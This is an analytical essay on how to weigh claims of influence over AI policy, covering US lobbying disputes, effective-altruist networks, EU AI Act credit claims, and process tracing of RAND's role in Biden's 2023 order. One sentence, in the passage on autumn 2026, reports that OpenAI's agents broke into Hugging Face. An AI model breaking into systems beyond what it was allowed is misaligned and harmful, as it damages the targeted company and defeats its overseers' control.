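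The accusation also applies to some on the accuser's own side. Wired found that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, had paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. One post carried an advertising label that did not name the client. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of Wired's findings, adds that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat. Spokespeople for OpenAI and Palantir denied that their companies had funded the effort, though executives from both support the super PAC.

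In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked the super PAC to accounts that mock people worried about AI, citing the accounts' timing. A page called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and it switched to AI in October, when the nonprofit began campaigning in public. An account that argued with the page, a supposed sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", started posting about AI on the same day. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of OpenAI, so he isn't neutral either. The dates are good evidence that somebody ran the two accounts together, but weaker evidence of who paid.

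None of this makes the accusation against the safety groups false, since Public First Action does take money from donors it does not name. Companies are often right about what a bill would cost them and which groups lobbied for it, because they pay people to read the drafts and attend the meetings. They are much less reliable about why other people support a bill. An executive whose firm would bear the cost has a motive to attribute support to donors when it comes from voters who want the rule.

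Which way an investor is biased depends on what they have invested in. Sacks runs a venture capital firm, and Krishnan used to be a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). When Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic. An evaluator who corrects for Sacks's holdings therefore has to correct for Hoffman's too.

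### Politicians who need an opponent

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea, which was politically difficult because many voters share their worry. A Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 63 per cent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Attacking effective altruists is less politically risky than attacking those voters. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70 per cent leaned left and the average age was 32. If Republicans who worry about AI come to associate the worry with young left-wing philosophers, some may drop it before Congress acts. Nolan and Forlini interpret the attacks as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

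The campaign used several channels at once. Trump wrote on social media that people who warn about AI would turn out to be "working for people that do not have the best interests of the United States" (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026). Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists "as the enemy". The Defense Department's slogan about Americanism was part of the same campaign. Slogans and memes are almost pure cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, since they contain nothing that anyone could correct.

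A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote the memo that Curi and Caputo reported on 24 September, and it circulated inside the White House that week. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the network and called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". The memo's list of causes included abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but the adviser did not connect any of them to Dario Amodei.

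The family tie to Karnofsky is real, and Scribner notes that Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. An evaluator can accept both facts as evidence of presence. But the word "pipeline" suggests that the money produced the warnings, which needs separate evidence, and the mention of shrimp is meant to make the reader dislike everyone named nearby.

By November AFP was calling the document "a White House memo". A paper by an outside adviser, who may want to impress the president, had become something close to a government position, though its evidence had not changed.

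A second document shows how closely an accuser can fit a message to its audience. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a brief of unknown origin, meant for Trump to read before he dined with Amodei. The brief copied Trump's posting style. It mocked Amodei for claiming that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs "as soon as this year", and added "WRONG!" Amodei had told Axios in May 2025 that this could happen within one to five years, so the brief used only the earliest date in his forecast and called it wrong with years left to run. The brief was more accurate in citing Anthropic's falling-out with the Pentagon, which did happen and which gives Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth his own quarrel with the company.

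### Lawmakers who want to look independent

A member of Congress who sponsors a bill has the opposite incentive from a president who wants someone to blame. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members spend much of their effort claiming credit. A senator who admits that a billionaire's nonprofit supplied a clause gives up some of the credit and makes the bill easier to attack. So lawmakers probably understate outside help on their own bills, and may overstate it on bills they dislike.

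The spokespeople in Bordelon's article stressed that senators decide for themselves, and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban left ControlAI out of their press materials. Custom partly explains such omissions. California legislators routinely name the outside groups that sponsor a bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office did for SB 53, the state's 2025 law on transparency at AI companies. Congress has no such custom, so when its members don't name a group, that is weak evidence of concealment.

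Lawmakers still know better than anyone what they believed before lobbyists approached them and whether they read the proposal that supposedly persuaded them. Their accounts of this are more credible when an earlier speech or bill supports them.

### One lobby, described as beaten and as powerful

In October 2025, Sacks and Krishnan both worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and wanted to stop state regulation. Sacks said a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" was behind the state bills. The same week, Krishnan wrote that the EA and AI safety lobby had been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence and credibility.

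Both the claim that the AI safety lobby is powerful and the claim that it is weak are useful to the people who make them. If the lobby is weak, industry need not bargain with it. In *the devil you know*, Leicht reported that people on the technology industry's side of the Republican coalition were asking why they should compromise "when we hold all the cards". Calling the lobby weak also lets people dismiss complaints about Sacks as resentment at losing. Mowshowitz objected that people were angry because Sacks had falsely accused Anthropic. A later section examines whether the accusation was false.

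If the lobby is strong, on the other hand, stopping it is urgent, and donors have reason to give more to its opponents. Opponents can also dismiss unfavourable public opinion as the product of a strong lobby. In November 2025 Sacks argued that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, according to Fortune (2025). He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

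Older polling weakens Sacks's argument. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported an Ipsos survey, done before ChatGPT came out, in which the figures were 78 per cent for China and 35 per cent for the United States. That gap of 43 points is almost the same as the 44 points in the poll Sacks cited, and Americans had become slightly more positive by the later poll. A campaign might have kept Americans from warming to AI faster, but the gap existed before most of them had heard of the groups he blames.

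Safety advocates sometimes prefer to portray their movement as powerful too. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that Sacks attacked because he was concerned the movement was growing. That explanation flatters the movement, which gives insiders a reason to offer it.

Krishnan's post described a lobby that had lost influence, but also accused it of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through its influence in California. These claims could well be consistent, because a group can lose influence in the White House after an election and keep it in California. Trump's claims are harder to reconcile, since he described people whose climate "hoax" had never worked as dangerous revolutionaries. Before treating two accusers as contradicting each other, an evaluator should write down the place, date and policy that each had in mind. This may show that Sacks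 and Krishnan disagree about very little.

### Why a reputation for power is a poor measure of it

Political scientists had this argument about cities in the 1950s. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter studied who ran Atlanta. He gathered lists of prominent people, asked a panel of judges to choose the most influential, and interviewed those they chose. He concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, made the important decisions.

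Raymond Wolfinger criticized the method of asking people who holds power in "Reputation and Reality in the Study of 'Community Power'" (1960). People asked to name the powerful may mean the rich, the respected or those who get their way. Someone may have great influence over schools and none over roads, which a general question about power doesn't reveal. The people asked may also be mistaken, because even active politicians see only part of what goes on. A researcher who asks for the names of a city's top leaders will get a list whether or not such a group exists.

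In much of the coverage of AI policy, reporters use Hunter's method without the panel. They ask people in Washington who has influence and print the answers, which were Open Philanthropy's network in 2023 and IBM and Meta in 2024.

Boasts also strengthen the reputation. The Washington Examiner supported its 2025 accusation by citing what RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told his staff at an internal meeting in October 2023, that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive action. His staff would have liked to hear this, and the newspaper wanted its readers to think RAND was powerful. If Matheny exaggerated, both he and the newspaper benefited. Because the article relies on his claim, the two count as a single source.

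Wolfinger proposed studying actual decisions instead. Robert Dahl did so in New Haven for *Who Governs?* (1961), tracing choices about redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that mostly different people influenced each. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that some power lies in keeping a question from coming up for decision. A study of recorded votes would miss a company that quietly keeps AI licensing off a committee's agenda, or a nonprofit that gets it on. A reputation for influence can also create influence, because staff return the calls of people they think are important. For both reasons, evaluators can use a reputation as a lead, but they still have to trace the influence to a particular decision.

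### The Powell memo

People have argued for more than fifty years about an older story of a plan and a network. On 23 August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer in Virginia, sent the US Chamber of Commerce a confidential memo titled "Attack on American Free Enterprise System". He urged business to defend itself in universities, the press, politics and the courts. Two months later President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court. Over the next decade conservatives built think tanks, legal foundations and a large lobbying force, and many writers now treat the memo as the blueprint for that work.

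Mark Schmitt, a liberal writer on politics, disputed this in "The Legend of the Powell Memo" (American Prospect, 2005). He argued that the memo played little part in conservatives' own account of their rise and that its fame came largely from liberals, much later. In his telling, there was no master plan, and many people started their own organisations, some of which failed. The legend appealed to liberals because it implied that they could win the same way, with a plan and enough money from donors. Here conservatives' opponents exaggerated the memo's influence, and the exaggeration served a fundraising purpose.

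There is some good evidence that the memo mattered. Lee Edwards wrote in his 1997 history of the Heritage Foundation that it had stirred Joseph Coors, the brewer whose $250,000 helped to start the foundation. Edwards was sympathetic to Heritage, but he published this eight years before Schmitt wrote, so later liberals did not invent the link. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), treat the memo as part of a real mobilisation, and report that the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982.

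The lobbying figures show that business organised, which Schmitt could accept, but new regulation is an obvious alternative cause. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency its main powers and created the workplace safety agency at about the time Powell was writing, and firms facing new regulators would have hired lobbyists without any memo. The evidence about Coors is much stronger because it connects the memo to a named reader and a particular gift. It supports a claim about one donor and one think tank, but doesn't show that the memo was a blueprint for the whole movement. There is still no comparable evidence for Bordelon's 2021 fellowship page, because no lawmaker or staffer has been shown to have acted differently because of the people it recruited.

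## What insiders say about their own influence

People inside the AI safety community also have reasons to overstate or understate their influence, depending on the audience. Donors want to hear that their money changed something, recruits that a job in government matters, and allies that their side is winning. But lawmakers want the credit for their own bills, and reporters and opponents may treat any admission of influence as a scandal. A policy director can write in an annual report that her organisation helped to win a clause, then tell a newspaper that it only answered questions, without telling an outright lie in either case.

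### Comparing what one organisation tells each audience

An evaluator can compare what one organisation told different audiences about a single event, such as a vote or the adoption of a clause. A statement deserves more weight if it is against interest, meaning that it puts the speaker at a disadvantage with the audience that hears it. The same claim of influence can hurt an organisation when made to reporters and help it when made to donors.

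| Audience | Claims a large role | Claims a small role or admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| Donors, recruits, allies | Likely whether or not it is true, so it adds little | Costly, so it deserves more weight |
| Press, lawmakers, opponents | Usually costly, so it deserves more weight | Likely whether or not it is true, so it adds little |

If an organisation's accounts of its influence differ between audiences, somebody probably tailored at least one of them, and the evaluator can investigate the differences. If the accounts agree, tailoring is less likely, though the organisation may have exaggerated to everyone in the same way.

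Opponents read annual reports and conference talks online, so the boldest claims of influence are probably in private grant reports. Some advocates, such as those selling a book, also gain from looking powerful in the press.

### Matheny's speech to recruits

Before he became RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny ran IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) said that in the White House budget office "even fairly junior positions can have incredible influence". He reasoned that a 10 per cent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a billion dollars in expectation. That figure assumes that an official who affects the decision moves all the money. If the official moves only 1 per cent of it, the expected effect falls to $10 million. Matheny also gave no evidence for the 10 per cent chance.

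He said government was nowhere near saturated with effective altruists and asked listeners to contact him about jobs, "mostly because I really need the help". Because he was recruiting, a large claim from him is weak evidence. But he also made claims that an outsider could check, such as that IARPA had co-led the White House's strategy for AI research.

Eight years later, critics used the boast against him. Fox News (2025) quoted it in a story suggesting that effective altruists might obstruct Trump's AI plans. An unnamed former Defense Department official claimed that Matheny had since "made good on every single one of his calls to action" to infiltrate government, think tanks and contractors. Fox News did not name anyone he had placed. It also misquoted him slightly, as "wield incredible influence", and left out that he was talking about the budget office. The speech covered global health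 and animal welfare as well as AI. The critics treated a recruiter's estimate of what junior officials could do as evidence of what his recruits had done.

RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. The spokesperson also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that RAND researchers had provided analysis to inform it when policymakers asked.

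The denial covers only Matheny, and RAND would have wanted to make it whether or not it was true. RAND had less reason to make the concession about the researchers, because Trump had revoked the order and RAND was trying to show his administration that it could be useful. The concession also fits Matheny's remark to his staff in 2023 that RAND's work had informed a coming executive action. So an evaluator can be fairly confident that RAND had access. The evidence that it influenced the order's text is weaker. Fox News said the order mirrored effective altruists' goals, but its example was a statement that AI's benefits depend on mitigating its risks, which many governments have said.

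Other people in the movement have recruited in similar terms. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, quotes someone on the Effective Altruism Forum who wrote that it was "very feasible" to be "absurdly impactful" through US policy work. The Center added that an individual's impact on policy is extremely hard to measure.

Some insiders have learned not to talk about their influence. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Tom Kalil, who worked on science policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, and listed why people get more done by not taking credit as one of the topics. Insiders who follow that advice make no public claims for evaluators to examine.

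### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with strict duties for a system that screens job applicants, for example, but not for a spam filter. The draft contained little about general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie thousands of products. In December 2023, negotiators reached a deal on the final Act, which places duties on companies that build these models and stricter duties on those that build the most capable ones. Several groups say they contributed to that change.

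The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has described its part in shaping the EU AI Act to several audiences. In May 2022, France, which then chaired the Council of the EU's national governments, proposed that the Act cover general-purpose AI. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this to subscribers under the heading "France backs major FLI position". In the *2024 Annual Report* (2026), which opens with a letter to "Friends of FLI", FLI's leaders called the Act a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work".

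The institute's head of European policy was more modest in public. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, credited first the Slovenian and French governments for their work while chairing the Council, then the Parliament, and then the political urgency that ChatGPT created. He mentioned his own institute in one sentence, as one of several groups that had warned of the gap in August 2021. According to his biography under the article, however, he "contributed to shaping" the provisions.

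The institute's claims therefore vary slightly with the audience. "Helped shape" is as vague as sayerji's "consulted on", and the institute doesn't name a sentence that it changed in either place. The Future of Life Institute gave its most restrained account to supporters in *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), which credited the deal to pushback from experts, academics, civil society "and many others". The ten achievements it was proudest of that year included a conference talk and a short film but not the Act. This modesty deserves some weight, but the newsletter had opened with the Act, so the institute may have left it off the list to avoid repetition.

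#### Did the institute persuade France?

The claim about France can be tested. In March 2022, as Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told a European Parliament hearing that general-purpose systems should have to meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two months later, the French text required developers of these systems to show the same qualities. But those words were already in the Act, and anyone extending its existing duties to general-purpose systems would have used them.

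Just before the French announcement, the institute also held a workshop on the subject for assistants in the European Parliament. The French text came from the Council, a different institution, so the workshop probably had little influence on it.

The biggest difficulty is that in November 2023, according to the institute's own newsletter, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, and negotiations came to a halt. By then France had a young AI company, Mistral, to protect. The government may have agreed with the institute in 2022 and later changed its mind, or it may have had its own reasons all along. Either way, the headline overstated how secure France's support was.

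#### The Future Society

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, can point to a closer resemblance between its proposal and the law. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 2023) proposed sorting providers into three tiers. Providers of cutting-edge models, then about ten, would have the full set of duties. Providers of other general-purpose models would have fewer, and the more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have fewer still. Under the proposal, regulators could temporarily use the computing power spent on training as a proxy for how general a model's capabilities were. The final Act also has stricter duties for the most capable models, and it presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

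The Parliament had already adopted tiered rules for foundation models in June, though, so the idea of tiers did not start with this paper. The use of computing power is more distinctive, and its origin would have to be traced separately.

In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), a public appeal to governments and the Parliament, The Future Society praised the rules for general-purpose models without claiming any part in them. Lawmakers were about to vote and were unlikely to welcome a lobby taking credit, so the group's silence about its own role is weak evidence that it had little influence. An evaluator would also need to see what the group told its funders about the rules, but nonprofits seldom publish such reports.

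#### Rival claims on the same articles

Groups outside the AI safety community also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute and several other organisations and researchers, with more than 50 signatories, argued that the Act must not exempt it. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI safety community, was one of the leaders of that effort. As with the three groups in the invented Senate case, this overlap probably reduces each group's counterfactual impact.

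Funders on the human rights side have made large claims too. The director of the European AI & Society Fund wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* that the fund's community had "played a pivotal role" in the year's conversations about AI. She also credited the work of the fund's partners with "potentially significant measures" in the Act, despite intense industry lobbying. An evaluator should discount these claims as heavily as those in the Future of Life Institute's report, since donors were reading both reports.

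AI companies also lobbied on these provisions, seeking lighter rules. OpenAI argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, and some of its suggested changes went into the law, according to The Verge Today, which cites Time. In an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked negotiators to reject a planned tier for "general purpose systems at scale". The final Act has no tier of that name, but it does have a stricter one for models that pose systemic risk, so Google and the nonprofits could each tell their own side that they had won.

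The lobbying continued after the law passed. The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show that they comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* uses insider interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies won a much weaker code than was possible. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to make companies look powerful.

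Even people who worry about the Future of Life Institute seem to think it has had some success. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico story, reported that most agreed the institute had been effective in Brussels, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. This is only evidence of the institute's reputation, though.

The best-supported claim is that the institute was early, since it raised the problem more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and Tegmark got a hearing in Parliament. Its arguments plausibly helped the Council have a position on general-purpose AI ready when ChatGPT arrived. It is much harder to believe that the final Act would have left these models out without the institute, because after ChatGPT almost any negotiator would have struggled to defend the omission.

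### A book, a hacking incident and six members of Congress

American advocates made larger claims in the autumn of 2026, when lawmakers suddenly wanted to talk to them. Mowshowitz credited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with winning over Representative Greg Casar. Mowshowitz also quoted Soares's account, from New York magazine's Intelligencer, of a meeting planned with one representative. More members kept stopping in, until about six had come through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left.

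A lot else had changed by then. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning. The pollster David Shor reported that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. Senators held a hearing on rogue AI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

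Soares also said that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. This is a statement against his interest as an author, since the book came out in September 2025 and did not draw such crowds for most of the following year. The members came after the hacking and the resignation, which explain their coming better than the book does. The book may explain why they came to Soares, and perhaps what they already believed when they arrived.

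Mowshowitz gives a similar account, writing that the book laid the groundwork for Casar and others to react to the incident and the resignation. An evaluator would want to know when Casar read the book and what he had said about AI before that. Casar's own word that the book influenced him would help only somewhat, because a politician loses much less by crediting a book than by crediting a lobbyist.

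### What researchers have found about credit claiming

Evaluators who study other causes know this problem well. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), political scientist Steven Teles and writer Mark Schmitt warned that several groups will present themselves as the decisive force behind any law, although no single organisation produces one. They compared two American campaigns of similar size and skill, and wrote that luck may have been the main reason health care reform passed in 2010 while the bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor.

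If they are right, an evaluator who studies only successful campaigns will find skill everywhere. Teles made the same point in a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, where he compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Most days nothing happens, and advocates don't control when something does, but those who haven't prepared will waste the opportunity. The comparison fits the autumn of 2026 quite well, because a book and its authors were ready before most lawmakers took an interest. It also means that a group can deserve credit for preparing without having caused the opportunity.

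Researchers have studied politicians' boasts more closely. In *The Impression of Influence* (2014), the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Sean Westwood and Solomon Messing analysed a very large collection of congressional texts and ran experiments on how voters respond to them. They found that legislators claim credit for much more than they deserve. Members announce projects long before work begins, and imply that they secured money they had little say over. This works because constituents respond to the action a member reports and give little attention to the size of the spending.

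The study tested voters, not donors, but a donor reading an annual report is in a similar position, with a list of activities and little idea of how much each one mattered. In its 2024 report, the Future of Life Institute credits its campaign against deepfakes with "an instrumental role in supporting" legislative efforts that included SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. A group can play an instrumental role in supporting a bill whether it passes or fails. Elsewhere in the report, the institute openly calls the veto a setback, which is more useful to an evaluator, although it goes on to predict that similar efforts will succeed in time.

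### Evaluators as insiders

Evaluators have clients, careers and friends, so their reports need the same test. Teles and Schmitt wrote their article partly for advocates. Teles called it "more of a shield than a sword", for use against donors who demanded proof of success in advance. An argument that funders should rely on trained judgement also benefits people whom funders might hire for their judgement. Practising evaluators, who had their own profession to defend, agreed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but replied that their field already had suitable methods.

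None of this makes either side wrong, and Schmitt criticized his own field harshly, telling Firetail that "so much evaluation is just self-justification". But the conflict of interest can be hard to see when the report looks like research. In September 2023 the European AI & Society Fund published a study of how civil society groups were handling the AI Act. *Making the AI Act work* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2023) found that these groups had developed high-level expertise and worked well together, but that there were serious concerns about whether they would have enough money, and it made recommendations for funders. Hickok and Rotenberg both lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that itself advises governments on AI rules.

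Their findings may well be right, but the publisher funded such groups, the researchers came from the same field, and the conclusions suited both. The Founders Pledge report on Horizon raises similar questions. To judge any such report, a reader needs to know who paid for it, who chose the interviewees, whether the evaluator once worked with them, and whether the funder could have stopped publication.

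Some safeguards help, though each has a cost:

- **Hiring an outsider.** An outsider has fewer friends to protect, but will probably learn less. Teles and Schmitt noted that advocates may hold back from a foundation's consultants and admit problems only to people whom they trust deeply.
- **Interviewing rivals as well as friends.** Teles and Schmitt expected close friends to be too generous and competitors for the same money too harsh, so hearing both exposes some of the bias. It takes longer, and an evaluator's questions may reveal a group's plans to its opponents.
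- **Choosing the cases, and promising to publish, before anyone knows the results.** A funder then can't bury a failure or study only its victories. The promise may make interviewees more cautious, and the funder has to pay for studies of campaigns that went nowhere.
- **Disclosing ties.** This is cheap, and it tells readers which way the evaluator probably leans. It doesn't tell them by how much, and some will use it as an excuse to ignore sound work.
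- **Writing down a forecast before the vote.** A group can record what it expects the law to contain with its campaign and without it, so that it can't invent the baseline afterwards. But a group that knows somebody will check may predict defeat to make any success look like its own. Good advocates also change their aims as politics changes, so a missed forecast doesn't always mean a failed campaign.

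## Checking an influence claim against drafts, dates and disclosures

An evaluator who knows which way each speaker tends to exaggerate still has to compare the claim with documents written for other purposes, such as drafts, testimony and grant records. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher takes one event and looks for the evidence that each possible cause would have left. The claim that the think tank RAND shaped President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 suits this method because RAND's chief executive and its critics have both made versions of it, and much of the related documentation is public.

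### The order of work

1. Fix the outcome. Write down which clause the claim is about, and in which version of the text.
2. Date the idea on both sides. Find the actor's earliest dated proposal and the first official document that contains the same idea.
3. Compare the wording, paying most attention to odd numbers and unusual phrases.
4. List everybody else who proposed the idea, including officials and the actor's opponents.
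5. Look for an account by somebody who took part in the decision.
6. Look for what is missing, and ask whether it would normally have become public.

President Trump's AI order of June 2026 shows why comparing drafts matters. It set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says the draft allowed 90 days for this and the signed order 30. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) also gives 30 days for the final text. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut "a minor win" for the technology industry and for advocates such as David Sacks, and thought the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. An evaluator could find out who got the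 period shortened, whereas nobody can sensibly say who won the order. Comparing the versions shows that the period changed but not who was responsible, and a lobbying firm has a reason to present any change in a text as somebody's win.

### Two kinds of trace

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how certain it would be to exist if the claim were true and how unlikely it would be if the claim were false. David Collier explained the resulting tests for a wider audience in "Understanding Process Tracing" (2011).

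If RAND shaped the order, somebody at RAND must have passed ideas to the White House, directly or through others, before 30 October 2023. A complete record showing that nobody had would disprove the claim. Finding such a contact would do little to confirm it, since dozens of other organisations also contacted the White House about AI that year. Van Evera called this a hoop test, because a claim has to jump through the hoop to stay in contention.

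Other evidence would be unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. The order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Suppose someone found a RAND draft from August 2023 containing the same number, and nobody else had proposed it by then. The match would be hard to explain unless the White House got the number from RAND or both got it from the same unpublished source. Van Evera calls this a smoking-gun test. Failing to find such a draft would be only weak evidence against RAND's influence, because most influence leaves no such document.

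An evaluator can use the same reasoning to judge when silence in the record is informative. Collier's teaching example was the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog does not bark when somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, because it would have barked at a stranger. An evaluator likewise needs some reason to think that a record would have mentioned an influence before treating its omission as evidence.

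### What each kind of record is good for

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill versions | When a clause appeared, changed or vanished | Who asked for the change; private drafts between versions |
| Comment filings | What a group asked an agency for, in its own words, on a known date | Whether officials read it or agreed |
| Lobbying disclosures | Who paid for registered lobbying, roughly how much, and on which subjects | What the lobbyist asked for; people outside the rules |
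| Grant databases | Who gave money to whom, when, and for what stated purpose | Whether the money changed what the recipient said |
| Visitor logs | That a named person came to see a named official | What they discussed; calls, emails and meetings elsewhere |
| Released emails | Who sent which words to whom, and when | What the recipient did with them; advice given aloud |

Lobbying disclosures mislead people most often, because they look like a list of everyone who tried to influence the government. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Neither testimony to a committee nor a written answer to an official's request for specific information counts as a contact. A RAND researcher who testified in September and then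 sent the White House a memo it had requested would have nothing to register. Neither would a Horizon fellow advising a senator, because the fellow is doing the work of the senator's staff. A think tank or fellowship would therefore probably be missing from the register whether or not it had influence.

Comment filings are better evidence of a position, but their dates matter. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards, on carrying out Biden's order. The research institute filed it on 14 February 2024, more than three months after Biden signed the order, so it could help explain what NIST did next but not what the order contained. Agencies often discuss the main comments when they publish a final rule, which can let an evaluator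 trace a group's request to an official's reason for accepting it. Presidents don't have to give such an explanation when they issue an executive order.

Emails come closest to direct proof, but in the RAND case the law keeps most of them from the public for now. Congress and the National Security Council are not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The public can first request Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, and he may have restricted some confidential advice until 2037. The White House science office must answer Freedom of Information Act requests, so an evaluator could start there.

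Document requests can still show how people came to work in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used released documents to show that Jason Matheny, while serving in the White House before he ran RAND, hired Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The documents establish how he was hired and who paid for it, but they contain nothing about where any policy came from, despite the word "shaped" in the headline. The reporters themselves note that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions.

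### The claim about RAND

Matheny made the earliest version of the claim himself in October 2023, when he told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and an executive action. According to the Washington Examiner, he expected the White House to take that action a week later. On 15 December, Bordelon published "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order" in Politico. Senator Ted Cruz summarised that article in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published (2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 of the order in particular. RAND's spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

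These versions describe different levels of influence. Someone can "inform" an order by briefing an official who then ignores the briefing, while a claim that someone supplied drafts is about the order's text. RAND's reply describes a level between these two and is the most useful of the three, because RAND conceded that it had recommended provisions even though it was trying to make its role sound small.

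Cruz overstated the remark when he told Matheny that he had "openly admitted" that RAND "assisted the White House in drafting" the order. Matheny's quoted words don't mention drafting, and he said them to his own staff. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its main funder had invested in Anthropic. His summary of Politico is probably sound where he cites a specific finding, because anyone can look up the article, but an evaluator should check the original for anything that matters.

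Matheny's remark also covers both the order and the Commerce Department's 17 October rule, which tightened controls on selling AI chips to China. The rule had its own authors and earlier versions, so evidence about it shouldn't count as evidence of influence on the order.

### The clauses, and their dates

People who say RAND shaped the order usually have in mind the duties in Section 4.2. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report on their work on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. They had to cover their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine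 its behaviour), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. No company needed permission to train or release any model.

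The public dates for RAND's ideas and the main alternatives run as follows:

- 8 March 2023: Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, advised a Senate committee to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He gave no threshold.
- 19 April: Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay.
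- 22 June: Matheny testified to the House Science Committee (2023).
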